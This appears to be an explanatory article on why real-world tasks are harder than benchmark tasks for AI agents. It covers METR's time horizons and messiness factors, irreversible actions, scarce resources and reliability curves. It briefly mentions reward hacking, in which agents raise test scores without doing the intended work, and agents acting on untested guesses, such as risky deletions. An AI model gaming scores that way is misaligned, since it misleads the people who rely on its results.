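# What makes real-world tasks hard for AI agents: irreversible actions, scarce resources, unclear causes and success that cannot be measured

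## How do real tasks differ from the tasks used to test AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works towards a goal by repeatedly using software tools and receiving the results. People use agents to repair software, search the web, manage email and run experiments. Researchers mostly measure how good an agent is by giving it test tasks, which have conveniences that a lot of paid work lacks. An agent that ruins a test task can start again from a fresh copy. Retries use few resources, each action gets a clear response, and a program marks the result. Predicting how an agent will do in an office or a shop requires knowing how much of its test score depends on these conveniences.

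*A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) formally defines a task as a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state for each action in each state. Another rule determines what the agent observes, which is usually less than the full state. For example, an agent repairing a website receives an error message but can't see the contents of most files until it opens them. The agent starts with a goal in words and a first observation. Each time it acts, the state changes and the environment returns a new observation. In most test environments, the agent must also take a final action to declare the work finished, so it has to recognise when it has reached the goal.

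The model writes a command, the software around it (the scaffold) runs the command and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a usage limit.

A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. The best-known measurements of how long a task agents can manage come from METR, a research non-profit. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster without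 breaking it.

A program scores every task automatically, without human judgement. METR also timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks to learn how hard they are for people. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline, and the 2025 paper used more than 800 of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average.

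### The 50% time horizon

Kwa and colleagues turn these lengths into one number per agent. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent an even chance of success. The curve is

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When t equals h the difference of logarithms is zero, and σ(0) = 0.5.

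Take an agent with a horizon of 2 hours, logarithms to base 2, and β = 0.6. For an 8-hour task, log h − log t = 1 − 3 = −2. Multiplying by β gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23, so the curve predicts success 23% of the time. For a half-hour task the same sum gives 77%. (The value of β is only for illustration, but it is a realistic one: it puts the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time about five times below the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of four to six times.)

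The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually take several times less time than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is also based on an even chance of success, but METR pointed out in a later note on the method that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

The human completion times behind these time horizons are less reliable than they appear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite have no usable human times, so an expert's estimate is used instead. The average human times also exclude failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Long time horizons are also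 hard to measure because the suite has too few hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Even if we knew exactly how long each task takes a human, that would leave much of its difficulty for AI unexplained. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as the time a task takes a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Subject matter presumably explains some of the difference between the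 tasks GPT-5 always solves and those it always fails. Another possible explanation is what METR calls messiness, meaning features of real tasks that benchmarks usually lack and that ought to make a task harder.

### What METR's test tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones. First, their tasks are scored automatically, so answers must be in a form that a program can check. This leaves less room for open-ended solutions and less need for sensible value judgements. Second, no task involves working or competing with another autonomous agent. Third, few tasks require the agent to make a limited resource last. Fourth, very few tasks punish a single mistake the way chess does, where one blunder can ruin a good position. The main exception is submitting an answer too early. Fifth, the environments are static, so typically nothing important changes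 unless the agent changes it.

These differences exist mostly to make testing practical. METR kept its tasks forgiving partly to hold down the cost of human baselines, since a person who ruins an eight-hour task in the second hour gives METR no usable completion time. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a single 160-hour baseline would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find an experienced programmer who was free for a month. Automatic scoring also saves money, because METR runs each model about 1,000 times across the suite.

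Automatic scoring can still go wrong. In its January 2026 revision of the suite, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks because they had confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring program, or easy ways for an agent to raise its score without doing the intended work (reward hacking).

Lee adds some differences that are harder to list. Workplace tasks connect to other tasks. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal shifts during the work, and people disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. METR's tasks, by contrast, are self-contained, and METR compares the person doing one to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing of the project's history.

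METR has started to remove some of the conveniences of test tasks. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs.

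### Sixteen factors and four features

To find out whether such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues at METR defined 16 factors that make a task messy. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which factors were present in each of the longer test tasks, and the number present is the task's messiness score. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even within this lower half of the scale, agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict.

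The list is not neutral. METR picked factors that looked likely to trouble models, which stacks it somewhat against the models of early 2025.

Eight of the 16 factors describe four features of real work: irreversible actions, resources that run out, unclear causes, and success that no test can measure.

**Irreversible actions.** An action is irreversible if nothing the agent does later in the task can undo its effect on the final result. METR has two factors for this. A task is "not easily resettable" if an agent would find it difficult to get back to the starting state, even without having made a glaring blunder such as deleting the entire working environment. The other factor, "irreversible mistake availability", is present if a person would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake, in the first half of their working time, that permanently lowers the score they could reach. This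 person is assumed to be at the 20th percentile of those with a background in the field and new to the particular task. A task can have the first factor without the second. For example, a routine letter cannot be unsent, but few people get one badly wrong.

METR's "resource limited" factor applies only to tasks that depend on something the agent can use only once and cannot easily replace. Using that resource wisely must also matter more to success than managing the ordinary allowance of time, computation and money that every test run has. METR's examples are a fixed number of queries to a checking program and guesses that each lower the final score. Outside tests, such resources include an advertising budget, a tissue sample and the days left before a deadline.

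**Ambiguous causation.** In some tasks, an agent can hardly tell whether an effect came from its own action (or inaction) or from something else. METR calls this factor "difficult counterfactuals" and counts it as present when the difficulty affects a part of the task that matters for success. A counterfactual is what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. In one of METR's two examples, an agent is speeding up a network of computers that occasionally suffers a cascade of failures, which nobody has told it about. It makes a small change and a cascade follows. The cause may be the change, a surge in traffic, or chance. In the other example, the agent adds logging to a program to observe it, and the logging changes the program's behaviour.

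METR's list of five differences doesn't include how clear causes are, but two of the five largely explain why causes are clearer in tests. When the environment doesn't change by itself and no one else acts in it, the agent causes nearly every change. Hartmann and Koller's formal version of the agent loop is even simpler, since the next state follows from the current state and the agent's action, with no separate term for chance.

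**Unmeasurable success.** No single factor matches this one. Four of them cover parts of it.

- *Not purely automatic scoring*: a person has to judge at least some outcomes, or the task has rules that the scoring program does not check.
- *Implicit generalizability required*: an agent could meet every stated condition and still produce something useless for the evident purpose, and the scoring takes this into account. METR's example is a small language model that hits its accuracy target but needs a minute to produce each fragment of text.
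- *Non explicit scoring description*: the agent does not know everything that counts towards its score, and the gap leaves it unsure what to do. It may have to trade speed against accuracy, say, without knowing the weight of either.
- *No provided verification mechanisms*: the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer or its score midway, and checking takes real work.

The first of these concerns the researchers who score the task, and the last concerns the agent. A task can have a good scoring program that the agent never gets to run. The agent then finds it about as hard to judge its success as if no program existed, but the researchers still get a clear score, which makes such tasks useful for experiments. They are a milder version of the problem than work that no program can score.

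The other eight factors lie outside the four features, though some contribute to them. Three are an environment that changes while the agent does nothing, opponents that exploit its weaknesses, and the need to coordinate in real time. Two require the agent to modify or improve itself. Two involve unfamiliar situations: the agent must gather information it could not have known beforehand, or an unusual constraint rules out the routine solution. The last factor is whether the task comes from real life, or represents a whole real-life job, without simplification.

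### A bug fix and a price change

Two invented tasks show how the ratings work. In the first, an agent has to fix a bug in a program with a thorough set of automatic tests. In the second, it has to change prices in a live online shop to increase the shop's profit.

| Feature | Fixing the bug | Changing the price |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | Absent. Version control restores any earlier copy of the code. | Present. The old price can come back in seconds. Customers who have gone to a rival may not. |
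| Consumable resources | Absent. The tests can run hundreds of times. | Present. Every trial uses up visitors, stock and selling days. |
| Ambiguous causation | Absent. The same code gives the same test result, so a new result means that the edit did something. | Present. Sales also move with the season, the advertising and rivals' prices. |
| Unmeasurable success | Mostly absent. The tests settle whether the bug is gone, though not whether the next programmer can follow the fix. | Partly present. The till counts this month's takings. Whether customers come back next year is a matter of waiting. |

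Applying METR's 20% test to the second case takes some judgement. One permanent mistake would be to misplace a decimal point and sell a week's stock at a tenth of its price. A more likely one is to change the price before recording a few normal weeks of sales, because the "before" figures can't be collected afterwards. A below-average shop manager who is new to this shop could easily do that in the first half of the job, so the factor is probably present.

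Random variation in sales makes it hard to tell whether a price change affected them. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 visitors a week and 2% of them buy, which makes 20 orders. Chance alone moves that figure by four or five in a typical week. If the new price cuts orders by a tenth, from 20 to 18, the shop would need about 38 weeks at each price to distinguish the difference from chance (at two standard deviations). By then the season would have changed too, which could also affect orders.

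But the four features are separate, and small changes to the bug fix can introduce them one at a time. If the agent is allowed only five test runs, it has a consumable resource to manage. If the bug is in a script that rewrites a customer database with no backup, a careless run does permanent damage, though everyone can tell afterwards whether the script worked. If the bug is a crash that occurs once in several hundred runs, the agent can undo its edits but still not know whether they helped. And if the instruction is to make the code easier to read, there is no risk of damage or shortage of resources, but the tests no longer measure whether the job is done.

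The shop has all four difficulties at once, and the usual remedy for one makes another worse. An agent can test whether price caused a fall in sales by showing two prices to two random halves of the visitors, but this uses up visitors and leaves each price with half the traffic. A cautious agent would limit the damage from a bad price by trying it briefly on a few customers, but a trial that small gives very little evidence about cause. METR's messiness score cannot capture these conflicts because it adds one point for each factor, whatever else is present.

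## Do agents do worse on messy tasks than on clean tasks of the same length?

In METR's 2025 study, agents did worse on messy tasks than on clean tasks of the same length. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. But the result only covers models released up to the spring of 2025, and METR chose the factors partly because models seemed to struggle with them. The result also depends on whether the time a task takes humans is a fair measure of its difficulty, which critics dispute.

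### Separating messiness from length

Kwa and colleagues found that messy tasks also tend to be long, and that very few short tasks are messy. Agents fail more often on long tasks anyway, so if we compared messy tasks directly with clean ones, we would blame messiness for failures caused by length. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's headline result. But those tasks are also longer, so the 30% figure reflects both length and messiness.

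Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of length by taking an agent's observed success rate and subtracting the rate predicted from its time-horizon curve. The difference is the excess success rate. For example, an agent with a 2-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of about 23% on an 8-hour task. If it succeeds in 10% of its attempts, its excess success rate is −13 percentage points.

Models tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks. The average correlation between two models' excess success rates is 0.38. If length were the only thing that made tasks hard, the excess would be random and uncorrelated between models, so something other than length makes certain tasks hard for agents in general.

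To see whether messiness was part of it, Kwa and colleagues compared the excess success rate with the messiness score on HCAST, the largest of METR's three sets of tasks. Its 97 tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. In a linear fit, the excess success rate falls by 0.081 for each additional messiness factor. Messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks (R² = 0.251). Subject matter, luck and errors in the human times could all contribute to the rest.

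The paper describes the slope as a fall of "roughly 8.1%" per factor, which almost certainly means 8.1 percentage points, because the figure that plots this regression defines excess success as the observed success rate minus the rate predicted from task length. Elsewhere the paper divides that difference by the predicted rate, which would make the fall 8.1% of the predicted rate. For a task with a predicted success rate of 50%, three extra factors would lower the rate to about 26% on the first definition and 38% on the second.

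The figure is still only rough, according to a footnote in the paper. If the success rate predicted from a task's length is 20%, three extra factors would bring it to −4%, which is impossible. The line is even less useful for very messy work, since no task scored above 8. Extending it from the average score of 3.2 to the 15 that a research paper might get would lower predicted success by 96 percentage points.

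The slope is unlikely to be due to chance, though. If the 97 tasks were independent, an R² of 0.251 would imply a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 11 percentage points per factor. They are not fully independent, because they belong to 46 families of similar tasks. Counting each family as a single observation widens the interval to about 4 to 12 points.

### What could distort the result

Messiness slows people down too, which increases the task's measured length and lowers the success rate that the curve predicts for agents. The slope therefore measures only how much more messiness harms agents than people.

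This comparison isn't fair because the human times come only from successful attempts, so they leave out the failures that messiness causes. Suppose an early mistake ruins half of all human attempts at a four-hour task. The people who avoid it still take four hours, so METR gives the task the same length as a four-hour task without that risk. An agent that makes the same mistake fails, and its excess success rate falls. Irreversible mistakes could therefore look like a special weakness of agents even if people make them just as often.

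Humans failed often enough for this to matter. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human contractors the same way they did for the models, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the contractors to spend up to eight hours on a task. They consider this figure artificially low, because many people gave up because they were bored or because another task would pay better.

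Errors in the human times could also exaggerate the slope. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Where METR had no usable attempt and relied on an estimate, the factor was four. If a task really takes eight hours but has a measured length of three, agents will fail it more often than the curve predicts. The task is also likely to be messy, because long tasks usually are, so the regression will wrongly attribute some of these failures to messiness rather than length.

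Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length. The curve therefore overestimates agents' success on 2-minute tasks and underestimates it on 30-minute ones. Since the shorter tasks are usually cleaner, this error would partly hide an effect of messiness within that range. Its overall effect on the slope is hard to guess without redoing the regression.

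The choice of factors is a more serious problem. METR's researchers had already noticed agents struggling without clear feedback on particular tasks. Two of the hardest tasks for their length were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", in which the agent has to work out a hidden function while using as few queries as it can. METR then rated tasks for features such as limited queries and the lack of a way to check answers. Testing an idea on the same tasks that suggested it makes a positive result more likely.

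Kwa and colleagues accept that this probably made the correlation too strong. They also expected adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released much earlier or later. Such a weakness can disappear quickly, as has since happened on a version of symbolic regression, one of the problem tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded on it, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 83% of the time, according to METR. The task is public, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

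### Which factors do the damage?

The published slope can't be used to isolate the effect of irreversible mistakes or scarce resources. The messiness score is a simple count of factors, so a limited number of queries raises it as much as an unusual constraint does. Few of METR's tasks involve scarce resources or single mistakes with serious consequences, so the slope is probably due more to other factors.

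In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried to separate the possible causes. The researcher had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 explore the environment of each of the longer tasks and rate the task on about 25 properties. These included whether an agent could always recover easily from a mistake and whether it could check its exact score as often as it liked. The researcher then compared the ratings with the excess success of four models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

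Only one of the properties tested had a statistically significant relation to success, and it was barely significant, on one of three statistical measures. That property was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

The properties may still hurt performance, because the confidence intervals were wide and all the tasks were software tasks that a program can score. An effect can also show up in a total score but not in the separate factors, because errors in rating the factors partly cancel out when added together. On the other hand, the researcher used newer models than METR had in 2025, so the effect may have faded as Kwa and colleagues expected. Newer models also fail fewer of METR's tasks, which leaves fewer failures to explain.

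A better way to isolate a difficulty is to change one thing about a task and keep everything else the same. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, did this for agents that type commands into a computer. They started from a successful attempt at a task and looked for a condition it relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then changed the environment so that the condition no longer held, without telling the agent, and kept the instructions and scoring program the same. They kept an altered task only if the old solution now failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once.

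All seven models tested did worse on the altered tasks. Average success rates fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points on three sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 was usually the strongest model, but its success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on the first set, from 93.2% to 71.7% on the second and from 88.8% to 79.7% on the third. Telling the agents what had changed recovered much of the loss. When they were not told, the agents often saw signs of the change but failed to work out what the signs meant.

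These hidden changes most closely match one of METR's 16 factors, a new situation that rules out the routine solution. The experiment gives much better evidence of cause than METR's regression, because the two versions of each task differ in only one respect. But Singh and colleagues deliberately chose changes that break the usual solution, so an ordinary surprise at work would probably hurt performance less. They also didn't time people on the altered tasks. A read-only folder slows a person down too, so part of the drop in performance may come from the tasks being longer.

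### The scrambled files

Kwa and colleagues at METR timed people in a small experiment that compared a task with a messier version of it. In the original task, the agent searches nested folders of research documents to answer a question about one of them: "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" For the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files uninformative names such as "final" and "my_file". They also removed the mention of the AR report from the question and said only that the answer was somewhere in the files.

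The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, also rose, from 34% to 50%.

The reason was a misleading clue in the original question, which called the document the "AR report" when its name was the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing and guessed. When the new wording left out the name, o1 searched more broadly and found the right document more often. The new wording therefore seems to have helped o1, and there is no sign that the scrambled names did.

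People took so much longer because the file names were scrambled. A person uses file names to decide what to open, and opening documents one at a time is slow. An agent can search the text of every file with a single command, so useless names hinder it much less. o1's problem was that it acted on a wrong assumption without checking it. Kwa and colleagues saw agents do this in other tasks too, for instance by guessing how to use an unfamiliar program and reading its instructions only after getting an error.

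The increase from 34% to 50% may be partly luck. Kwa and colleagues made about a hundred runs in total, and if o1 had 50 on each version, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The lack of a fall is harder to explain, because with a typical slope for METR's curve (β = 0.6), an increase in human time from 24 to 53 minutes should have lowered o1's success rate from 34% to about 21%.

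Agents also often fail tasks that people find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that use a computer by looking at images of the screen, and it estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task. Of the tasks that should be hard for people, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that should be easy. For example, a person can easily close a pop-up window that moves around, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do it reliably. None of METR's 16 factors covers visual perception.

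### Contractors and maintainers

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues studied this using problems in METR's own code that its staff had needed to fix anyway. They recorded how long the maintainers (the people who look after the code) took, and then gave some of the problems to outside contractors. The AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also tried them.

Maintainers marked the results as they would mark a colleague's work. A score of 1 means they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial faults, 0.25 that it needed small corrections first, and 0 that it needed a complete rethink. These are the four problems that both groups attempted, with the average score of each model:

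| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min (score 1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Change how a statistical calculation weights its data | 20 min | 113 min (score 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half of a two-part request | 5 min | 69 min (score 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min (score 0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

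The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The paper attributes this mainly to context, meaning what experienced staff know about the code, its past faults and what their organisation wants. METR's usual tasks need little context, so the gap should be smaller on them.

The models' results fit the contractors' times better. At the time, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. With β = 0.6, METR's curve predicts that o1 would succeed on these four problems about 80% of the time using the maintainers' times, and 33% using the contractors' times. o1's actual average score was 0.43. That score includes partial credit, so it is not quite a success rate, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion. But four problems with one contractor each are very little evidence, and one of the contractors worked on a slightly different version of the problem.

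Contractors often struggled because they had to learn about the tools that the code used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The ten comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model succeeded in about 30 attempts.

This is why METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers. If the gap of 5 to 18 times applied generally to work on familiar code, a task that takes those people two hours would take an experienced maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The maintainer's time is the relevant one for a company choosing between an agent and its own engineer.

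Lack of context also affects the messiness result, because it is one of the main ways real work differs from a test but isn't one of the 16 factors. Contractors take longer on tasks that need a lot of context, so METR records those tasks as longer. Such a task then looks like an ordinary long one, even if an experienced employee could finish it in five minutes.

### Is human time the right yardstick?

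Witkin believes METR's human times are too flawed to support any conclusion about how fast AI is improving. METR found its contractors mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and by his estimate got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50–100 an hour, so slower work earned more. It also offered bonuses, but the one for speed went only to the fastest person on each task. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes from these problems, and from the gap between contractors and maintainers, that the times are much too long and make the models look better than they are.

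Kwa and colleagues describe errors in the opposite direction. They say their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early to move on to tasks that would earn them more. Their time estimates also leave out failed attempts, which makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. In its current guidance, METR does agree with Witkin that the times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because experts in their own jobs know the background.

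A common defence of METR is that if all its task times are wrong by the same factor, the scale changes but the speed of improvement doesn't. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. A specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster than a contractor, but might take one hour on a task that takes a contractor eight. Correcting for this would shorten the times for long tasks more than for short ones and make progress look slower.

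One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) about the method's limits, replied that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even uneven errors would have little effect on the doubling time. By a rough calculation, if the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated tenfold relative to the shortest, the true range would be a factor of 1,000, and a doubling time of 7 months would become a little over 9. Growth would be noticeably slower but still exponential. The author conceded that METR has no human attempts for most of the longer tasks, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

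A reader commented on Witkin's article in Transformer that the graph clearly contains some information, so it should change people's views at least a little. Witkin replied that it should not change them at all, because it is too noisy to show anything beyond the fact that AI is getting better at software engineering. This seems too strong. Noise in the human times would weaken the relation between task length and success, but Kwa and colleagues found a close one across their whole suite, with an R² of about 0.8 between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate.

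Many of Witkin's objections barely affect the messiness result. If every human time were ten times too long, every time horizon would be too. The predicted success rates depend only on the ratio of human time to time horizon, so they would stay the same, and so would the slope. The slope would be wrong only if the errors in human times differed between messy and clean tasks. Ignoring failed human attempts probably causes such a difference, because messy tasks are longer and people fail long tasks more often.

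Another objection is that time doesn't measure difficulty at all, even when researchers measure it perfectly. Copying out a telephone directory takes weeks but no skill, while nearly everyone who attempts a short proof may fail. Tasks can be hard because they need patience, insight, dexterity or other people's trust, and it isn't obvious that hours can measure all of these. People and AI also have different limits. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a task that involves tracking many details takes them a long time but may be easy for a model.

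METR's method requires task length to predict success, even if length and difficulty are not the same thing. Researchers can check this separately for each kind of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR considers the relation too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful if β, which measures how strongly length predicts success, is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%. On METR's original tasks, β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length raises the odds of failure by about 82%.

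The time a task takes a human predicts AI success less well on other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian consider human time a strong predictor on METR's software tasks overall, but they note that METR found only a weak relation for questions about videos. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that it was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On work like that, comparing a messy task with a clean one of the same length wouldn't reveal much about messiness, because two clean tasks of the same length could already differ greatly in difficulty.

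## Why do irreversible actions make a task hard for an agent?

An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a long task if it can undo them. It can't undo an irreversible action, and a simple model shows roughly how much this matters.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps. At each step the agent makes an error with probability e, and it notices and repairs a share r of its errors. Any error it leaves in place ruins the task. The probability that a step produces a lasting error is then e(1 − r), and the probability of getting through the whole task is

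p(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none of them succeeds at a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. Without repairs, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% to do as well.

Most tasks mix steps that the agent can undo with a few that it can't. Suppose ten of the 100 steps are irreversible, and the agent still repairs nine in ten of its errors on the other ninety. With a 1% error rate per step, its success rate is 0.999^90 × 0.99^10, or about 83%. The ten irreversible steps cause slightly more failures than the other ninety together, so extra care is most useful on those ten.

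The model treats errors as independent, although an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably make the same mistake repeatedly. It also leaves out the time and money that repairs take.

Repair matters because agents have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of old and new models and found that, from GPT-4o onwards, models recovered from mistakes much more often. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, tried many times to fix it and gave up. A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also introduced errors, duplicating code and breaking the file's indentation, but then rewrote the file from scratch.

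That worked because a broken file does no lasting harm. If the first bad edit had been permanent, both models would have failed. In the formula, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts success on 100 reversible steps from 61% to 90%, but success on 100 irreversible steps stays at 37%. Some of the growth in time horizons therefore won't carry over to irreversible work, though nobody has measured how much.

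### Dead ends and looking before acting

In terms of Hartmann and Koller's formal description of a task, with its states, actions and goal, the worst outcome is a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. An agent reaches a dead end if it deletes the only copy of a database that the task depends on. Many irreversible actions don't lead to dead ends. An agent that sends the right letter to the right person can't unsend it, but it has finished the job. Other permanent mistakes only lower the best result the agent can still achieve.

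An agent usually sees only part of the state, so it can enter a dead end without noticing and keep working for hours.

Trial and error is a good way to learn when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent has to delete the obsolete copy of a folder and is 80% sure which of two folders that is. If it can restore a deleted folder, it may as well delete the more likely one and see whether anything breaks. If it can't, guessing has a one in five chance of permanently deleting the wrong folder. Opening both folders first takes one more step and removes most of that risk.

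The agents of early 2025 often skipped that extra step. Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that identifies it. A wrong guess about an encoding wastes a few seconds, and a wrong guess about a deletion does little more harm in a test or training environment that resets. The same habit is dangerous on a live system, where a deletion may be permanent.

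When an agent can't find out enough in advance to know whether an irreversible action is safe, it can still choose one it can undo, such as renaming a folder instead of deleting it. But the reversible action may not achieve the goal, as when the agent needs to free disk space and renaming the folder frees none.

### How long a task can an agent do 99% of the time?

A 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, is more useful for work the agent can retry. If each attempt is independent and has a 50% chance of success, and someone can reset the task and recognise a correct result, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the first attempt is final, the chance remains 50%. For irreversible work, people need to know the length of task the agent can complete 99% of the time.

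METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could badly distort the result. The available estimates are therefore extrapolated from a curve fitted to results at lower reliability.

The simplest such curve comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

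p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, which in this model is the agent's half-life. This is the same compounding formula, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/69.

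METR measured a gap of four to six times between the 50% and 80% horizons, wider than the factor of 3.1 that Ord's model predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord considered, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a factor of about four. Ord thought that was close enough, given how noisy the data were.

Newer data make that harder to defend. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted METR's type of curve to results from 20 models on METR's enlarged task suite. For 19 of them, the slopes imply that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Agents do worse on short tasks than Ord's curve predicts, and better on long ones.

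By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant hazard was probably wrong. He based this on a Weibull curve fitted by the researcher Gus Hamilton, p(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale and k sets how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and it was significantly below 1 for every model.

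The choice of curve hardly affects predictions at a 50% success rate but changes them greatly at 99%. The table shows the predictions for an agent with a 2-hour horizon, using typical slopes for METR's curve (β = 0.6) and Hamilton's (k = 0.6). The last column assumes that horizons double every seven months, the long-run rate METR found in 2025.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Time until the 99% horizon reaches 2 hours |
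|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (Ord, 2025) | 39 min | 104 s | 3.6 years |
| METR's curve | 24 min | 36 s | 4.5 years |
| Weibull (Hamilton) | 18 min | 6 s | 5.9 years |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in principle. The 99% horizons from the curves he compared differed by a factor of 20, more than those in the table. He calls these horizons deeply uncertain, which seems right, because the curves extend beyond the range where there are enough tasks to test them. A six-second horizon doesn't mean that an agent is unreliable at everything that takes longer.

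People's success rates fall off more slowly on long tasks. Given their horizon of 1.5 hours, a constant hazard would put METR's human contractors at 6% on six-hour tasks and 0.4% on twelve-hour ones, but they were still above 20%. (Ord's 2025 paper gives the predictions as 12.5% and 6.25%, which halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the real gap is larger than he thought.)

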